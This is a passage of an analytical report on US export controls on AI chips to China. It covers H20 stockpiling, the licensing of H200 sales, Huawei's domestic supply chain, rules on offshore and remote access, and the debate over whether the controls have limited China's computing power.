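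One million is the number of chips the companies requested, and quoting it as the number China obtained overstates the stockpile, perhaps by a lot. If "several billion" means $3 billion to $6 billion, the companies received between 250,000 and 500,000 chips at $12,000 each. Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge also suggests that much of the order never arrived, since the charge makes sense if Nvidia was left with many chips, or commitments to buy parts for them, that it could no longer use for China.

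The Information, a technology news site, had published a higher figure two weeks earlier. MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) relays its report, in which two people with direct knowledge said that Chinese companies placed at least $16 billion in H20 orders in the first three months of the year. This doesn't contradict Nikkei Asia's $12 billion, because The Information included companies besides the big three and may have counted ordinary orders along with the rush. Its figure also covers orders, not deliveries.

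Chinese companies bought the chips partly because they feared a ban, but their demand for computing power had also jumped after DeepSeek's success early in the year. In February, Tencent began building DeepSeek's model into WeChat, its messaging and payments app. Companies would probably have bought some of the million chips anyway, a little later. But an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major firm had been stockpiling the H20 because it was still legal and performed well. The companies were also looking at ways to use Nvidia chips abroad and speeding up their tests of Chinese ones.

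### What warning does to a control

Under a ban on new sales, buyers keep the chips they already have. If Chinese companies had received the whole million, they could have gone about a year without new supplies before falling behind their usual rate of purchase. If they received $3 billion to $6 billion worth, as was guessed, they gained three to six months. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba Cloud described the customers as "very calm" after the restriction and said their plans for new data centres that year had not changed. A supplier has reason to sound confident, but one would also expect calm customers and unchanged plans if the stockpile was meeting their needs. The April restriction was therefore likely to have very little visible effect in the following few months, whether or not it would matter later.

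The stock also lasts a long time because chips keep working for years. Lee told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still depended on H100s and H800s bought earlier for their training. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 for only part of one year, but Chinese companies were still training on it well after the 2023 rule banned further sales.

Some companies had asked BIS for longer notice of new rules so that they could prepare to comply. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. In 2023 it allowed only 30 days for most of the new rules. Nvidia still tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders early, before the mid-November deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Alibaba, ByteDance,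 Baidu and other Chinese firms had placed more than $5 billion of orders for 2024. The US government then told Nvidia that the chip limits applied immediately, and they took effect on 23 October, six days after their release.

Shortening the notice period has a limited effect when buyers can see a restriction coming. SemiAnalysis had assumed a ban on the A800 and H800 in its forecasts for months before October 2023, and Chinese companies began to prepare for the H20 restriction in 2024. Each new restriction gave them more reason to expect that the next China-specific chip would not stay legal for long either. But they didn't know when the H20 restriction would come, and the three companies, which wanted their chips by the end of May 2025, lost access in April. With another 30 days' notice, Nvidia could probably have delivered many more of the chips and taken a smaller charge.

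## Have the controls limited China's access to computing power?

The controls have kept most of the best AI chips out of China. They have probably reduced its total computing power by less than that suggests, because Chinese companies also use weaker domestic chips and get access to powerful ones abroad. Since 2025 Beijing has been keeping American chips out too, which makes the effect of the US rules harder to measure.

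Restricting chips gives one government control over another country's AI only if few companies make the chips, buyers have no ready substitute, and officials can trace where shipments end up. In China's case, the leading chips still come from very few companies, and the domestic substitutes are weaker and in short supply. The controls have worked worst at tracing shipments.

### Few suppliers, two governments

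Cheng and Li's *The Resilience Myth* described how few companies control some steps of chipmaking, and later reporting on AI chips supports this. *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, a December 2024 Nikkei Asia investigation, reported that all the top chip designers use TSMC's packaging for their AI products, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Washington can therefore cut off China's access to the best chips for as long as it wants by giving orders to a handful of companies.

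The US government has not always wanted to limit China's access. In July 2025, three months after stopping sales of the H20, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China's government then objected to the chip's use, S&P Global (2025) reported that November. On 8 December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200. That chip matches the H100's computing power, has more and faster memory, and has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

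Nvidia delivered H200s to China, but very few at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). US licensing may have been only part of the reason. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had pressured his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing, meanwhile, was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips had gone to ByteDance and Tencent. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A week later, Nvidia was still forecasting no data centre revenue from China, according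 to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

Nvidia sold more than it forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, announced the sales on 17 November and said Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips, but didn't explain why. Reuters had also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

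The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $12,000 each, roughly the price of an H20, $2.4 billion would buy only 200,000 chips, and an H200 should cost much more. The smaller deliveries fit better, because if all ten companies that Washington approved had bought 10,000 chips each, $2.4 billion would work out to $24,000 a chip. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, they may have arrived after the quarter ended, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

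If it is right, though, Beijing was holding back as much raw computing power as four million H20s would provide, four times the number that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for in their 2025 rush. A count of Nvidia chips in China in late 2026 would therefore be a poor measure of the US controls' effect, because China's own import policy would cause much of any shortage.

### Huawei's suppliers

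The December 2024 investigation looked at what Huawei did after it lost TSMC. It names no reporter, though it credits one of its photographs to Cheng. Unnamed executives described how Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA, and sent teams of them to work inside Chinese chip companies. The article gives three main examples:

- SJ Semiconductor, in Jiangyin, received a team in 2022 to improve its packaging. It now offers a viable alternative to TSMC's technology, with a peak capacity of about a tenth of TSMC's.
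- SiEn, in Qingdao, built two more plants and began test production at 14 nanometres. It was aiming for 7, which SMIC had already reached. TSMC was at 3.
- SwaySure, in Shenzhen, developed memory technology similar to that of Taiwan's Nanya and was exploring high-bandwidth memory.

None of the four companies responded to Nikkei Asia. The sources could know first-hand about visiting engineers and test production, but "viable" is a judgement. The article gives no defect rates or prices that would help readers check it.

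Nikkei Asia concluded that the controls had prevented China from making the most advanced chips and cut it off from the top foreign suppliers, but had sped up its replacement of foreign technology almost everywhere else. Chinese companies had developed competitive displays, batteries, camera lenses, circuit boards, metal casings and chip substrates (the bases that chips sit on). They had largely displaced US and Japanese suppliers of radio frequency chips in the Chinese market. The price of vapour chambers, which cool phones and laptops, fell from $12 to $2 apiece in a year.

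Most of these, with the important exception of packaging, are parts for phones and other consumer electronics, and a country can make them without being able to make a good AI processor. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that blacklisting Huawei helped its Chinese suppliers, but much weaker evidence that China was close to replacing Nvidia. The suppliers might have gained some of this business anyway, since Chinese companies were already strong in electronics.

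Besides Huawei, public laboratories also provided help, which was the subject of Cheng and Li's 2025 story, *China's state-backed labs provide a lifeline for U.S.-blacklisted chip suppliers*. It appeared in a prizewinning group of articles that, according to Nikkei Asia, are about how Chinese businesses get around US trade barriers. Some companies that lose their American partners can turn to the state for technical help as well as money, so putting them on the Entity List does less damage than their lost imports would suggest.

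By 2026 Huawei had also made progress on AI chips, though it was still short of them. The Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* draws on interviews with more than a dozen employees, business partners and industry experts. In May, He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip unit, presented a way of folding a chip's circuits into several layers, which adds computing power without smaller transistors. Many analysts had expected Chinese chipmakers to get stuck at 7 nanometres because they cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Huawei's method still has problems with heat, power use and manufacturing yield, and He Tingbo said it would not be ready for AI processors until 2030.

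For now, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 processors, and Huawei says it has more total computing power and memory than Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72. Each Huawei chip needs only about a fifth of an Nvidia chip's performance to achieve this, but the system needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei's manufacturing capacity is limited. SMIC is expanding its advanced production and Huawei is opening dedicated lines in 2026, but the Financial Times reports that demand still exceeds supply. A procurement executive at a leading Chinese technology company said that almost every Chinese AI chipmaker had sold out.

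### Chips outside China

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China. It can buy them through a foreign subsidiary and run them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, or rent computing power from a foreign company that owns them. Since November 2023 buying through a subsidiary has required a US licence, but the rule became unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce that rule, and exporters later asked whether the older requirement still applied.

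On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to supply firms with a Chinese parent, wherever those firms are. The guidance also let legitimate data centre operators keep using and servicing the equipment they already had. The licence requirement was not new, but Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, took the unexpected guidance as a sign that the best American chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relays a claim that such firms had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. That number is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, the offshore chips provide far more computing power than the H200s known to have reached the mainland.

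It did not deal with renting, which the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed in November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

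The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that "significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. About 760 H100s or H200s, or about 5,000 H20s, reach that level. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have more than two and a half times the threshold performance, so the rule covers training runs well below the largest. It restricts inference less, because a company can spread its users over several unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold at each.

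The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can often do other work, so someone would have to check what a data centre was running. That is harder than checking where a chip is, which officials already struggle to do. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. The same problem led Taiwan to prosecute alleged server smugglers.

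Nvidia has cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. The report, which cites three people familiar with the matter, says that many of the removed customers were small cloud companies that failed a tougher review in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that they can reapply. The size of the cut suggests that the earlier checks were not very demanding, though failing the review doesn't mean that a company sent chips to China.

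In November 2026 US officials and lawmakers gave new attention to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's inquiry, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Nvidia has since set up a board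 committee to oversee export controls.

Enforcement can be slow. Investigators had suspicions in 2024 but did not ask the manufacturer for its records until May 2025. In the meantime, companies can work through affiliates. A 2025 rule would extend some controls on listed organisations to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

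### Did the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long opposed giving up the Chinese market. He said in April 2026 that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Some evidence supports his view, despite his commercial interest in it. Huawei used to be one of the most demanding customers of TSMC, Samsung and Sony, and the blacklisting made it use that expertise to improve Chinese suppliers instead. A former TSMC executive told Nikkei Asia that Huawei's orders were helping SMIC learn faster.

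AI chips also improve when customers use them, find faults and write software for them. While Nvidia's products were easy to get, Chinese companies mostly avoided Huawei's, which were slower and harder to program. Nvidia had an estimated 95 per cent of the Chinese market in 2022. Haitong Securities put its share in 2024 at about 70 per cent and Huawei's at 25 per cent. The two estimates may use different methods, but a shift of that size is probably real. Huawei is now marketing systems with its own chips and DeepSeek's V4 model in the Middle East and Central Asia, so Nvidia could eventually lose customers outside China too.

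Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted to become self-sufficient anyway. It started its national chip fund in 2014, and He Tingbo wrote in 2019 that Huawei had already spent almost a decade preparing for an extreme scenario. Events in 2025 and 2026 also support their argument. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing discouraged or restricted the purchases. This evidence is imperfect because several years of sudden bans had given China good reason to distrust American supplies. Still, it is hard to argue that renewed sales would have ended Beijing's support for Huawei.

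The shortage of Chinese chips also weakens Huang's argument, at least for now. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an extra Nvidia chip in China adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. The limits on chip sales gave Huawei customers, but the limits on chipmaking tools restrict how many it can supply. Martijn Rasser of the research company Datenna told Nikkei Asia in 2024 that Huawei could get small quantities of good chips but its yields made them uneconomical. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, agreed about the economics but thought the results were good enough for China, which has plenty of electricity to run larger numbers of weaker chips.

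On this evidence, the controls sped up Chinese production of many components and gave Huawei a market for its AI chips, but kept the company from making anywhere near enough of them. Critics of the controls could still prove right in the long run if Huawei's layered chips work or if China develops its own advanced lithography machines.

### Top chips, total compute and model quality

Much of the disagreement over whether the controls work comes from people measuring different things. The controls have clearly limited China's access to the best chips. The Financial Times puts Chinese AI chips at least two generations behind Nvidia's most advanced products. Some Chinese start-ups hope to match Nvidia's B200, but their chips would not be in production before mid-2027.

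The controls' effect on China's total computing power is much less certain. Anyone estimating China's share of the world's AI compute would have to include Huawei's output, smuggled chips, old stockpiles and computing in foreign data centres, and the public figures for all of these are poor. They would also have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company counts as China's. Huawei's shortage and Chinese companies' interest in chips abroad do show that these companies want more computing power than they can get at home, though companies outside China want more too.

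Model quality is the least reliable measure of the controls because it depends on engineering and data as well as chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a modest number of chips, but they were Nvidia's H800s, which it could buy legally until late 2023. Chinese chips have done better in inference than in training, since a company can serve more users by adding more machines. In 2026, people familiar with Huawei's plans told the Financial Times only that the company hoped its next, larger clusters could handle training.
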